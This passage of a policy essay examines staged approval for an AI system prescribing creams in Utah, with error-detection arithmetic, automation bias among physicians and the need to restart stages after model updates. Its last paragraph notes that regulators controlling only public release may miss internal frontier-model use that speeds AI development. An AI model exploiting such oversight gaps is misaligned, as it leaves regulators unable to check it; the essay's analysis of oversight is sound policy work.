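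This approach addresses both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. The state learns from real patients, and the programme is easy to stop while doctors can still do the same work. It also limits the damage from mistakes. In the first stage, the physician can prevent a bad prescription. In the second, the patient may already have used the cream, but the physician can still correct the mistake. In the third, the physician will not see most mistakes.

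Each stage can miss mistakes. A mistake that affects 3 per cent of patients has about a 5 per cent chance of being missed in the first 100, and one that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61 per cent chance of being missed in the first 500. If the weekly sample then covers one patient in twenty, 20 patients on average will have experienced a mistake by the time the physician sees a case, however rare the mistake is. That number is acceptable if the mistake causes a mild rash, but not if it causes a fatal reaction.

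These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence that people tend to trust AI's output without enough scrutiny, and a doctor who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may not check the next one carefully. Some harms would not appear in any single case. If the list includes antibiotics, each prescription could be reasonable while all of them together encouraged resistant bacteria.

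The stages, as reported, also depend on how many patients the AI has treated rather than how well it has treated them. It would be safer to require an error rate below a set limit before each new stage, and to restart the stages when the company makes a major change to the model. Without a restart, the 501st patient might get a prescription from a model that no physician has checked. Restarting would be slow for a company that updates its model every few months, so Utah would have to choose between having the latest AI and testing it thoroughly.

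Staged approval is harder to apply to frontier models. A developer can first release a model to a few thousand customers, which Bengio and colleagues list among the standard ways of managing risk, but the developer may already be using the model internally to write code and carry out research. If the main danger is that AI speeds up its own development, a regulator that controls only public release would start checking too late. A waiting period like Amodei's applies to this internal use, although the regulator would need inspectors inside the company to check compliance.
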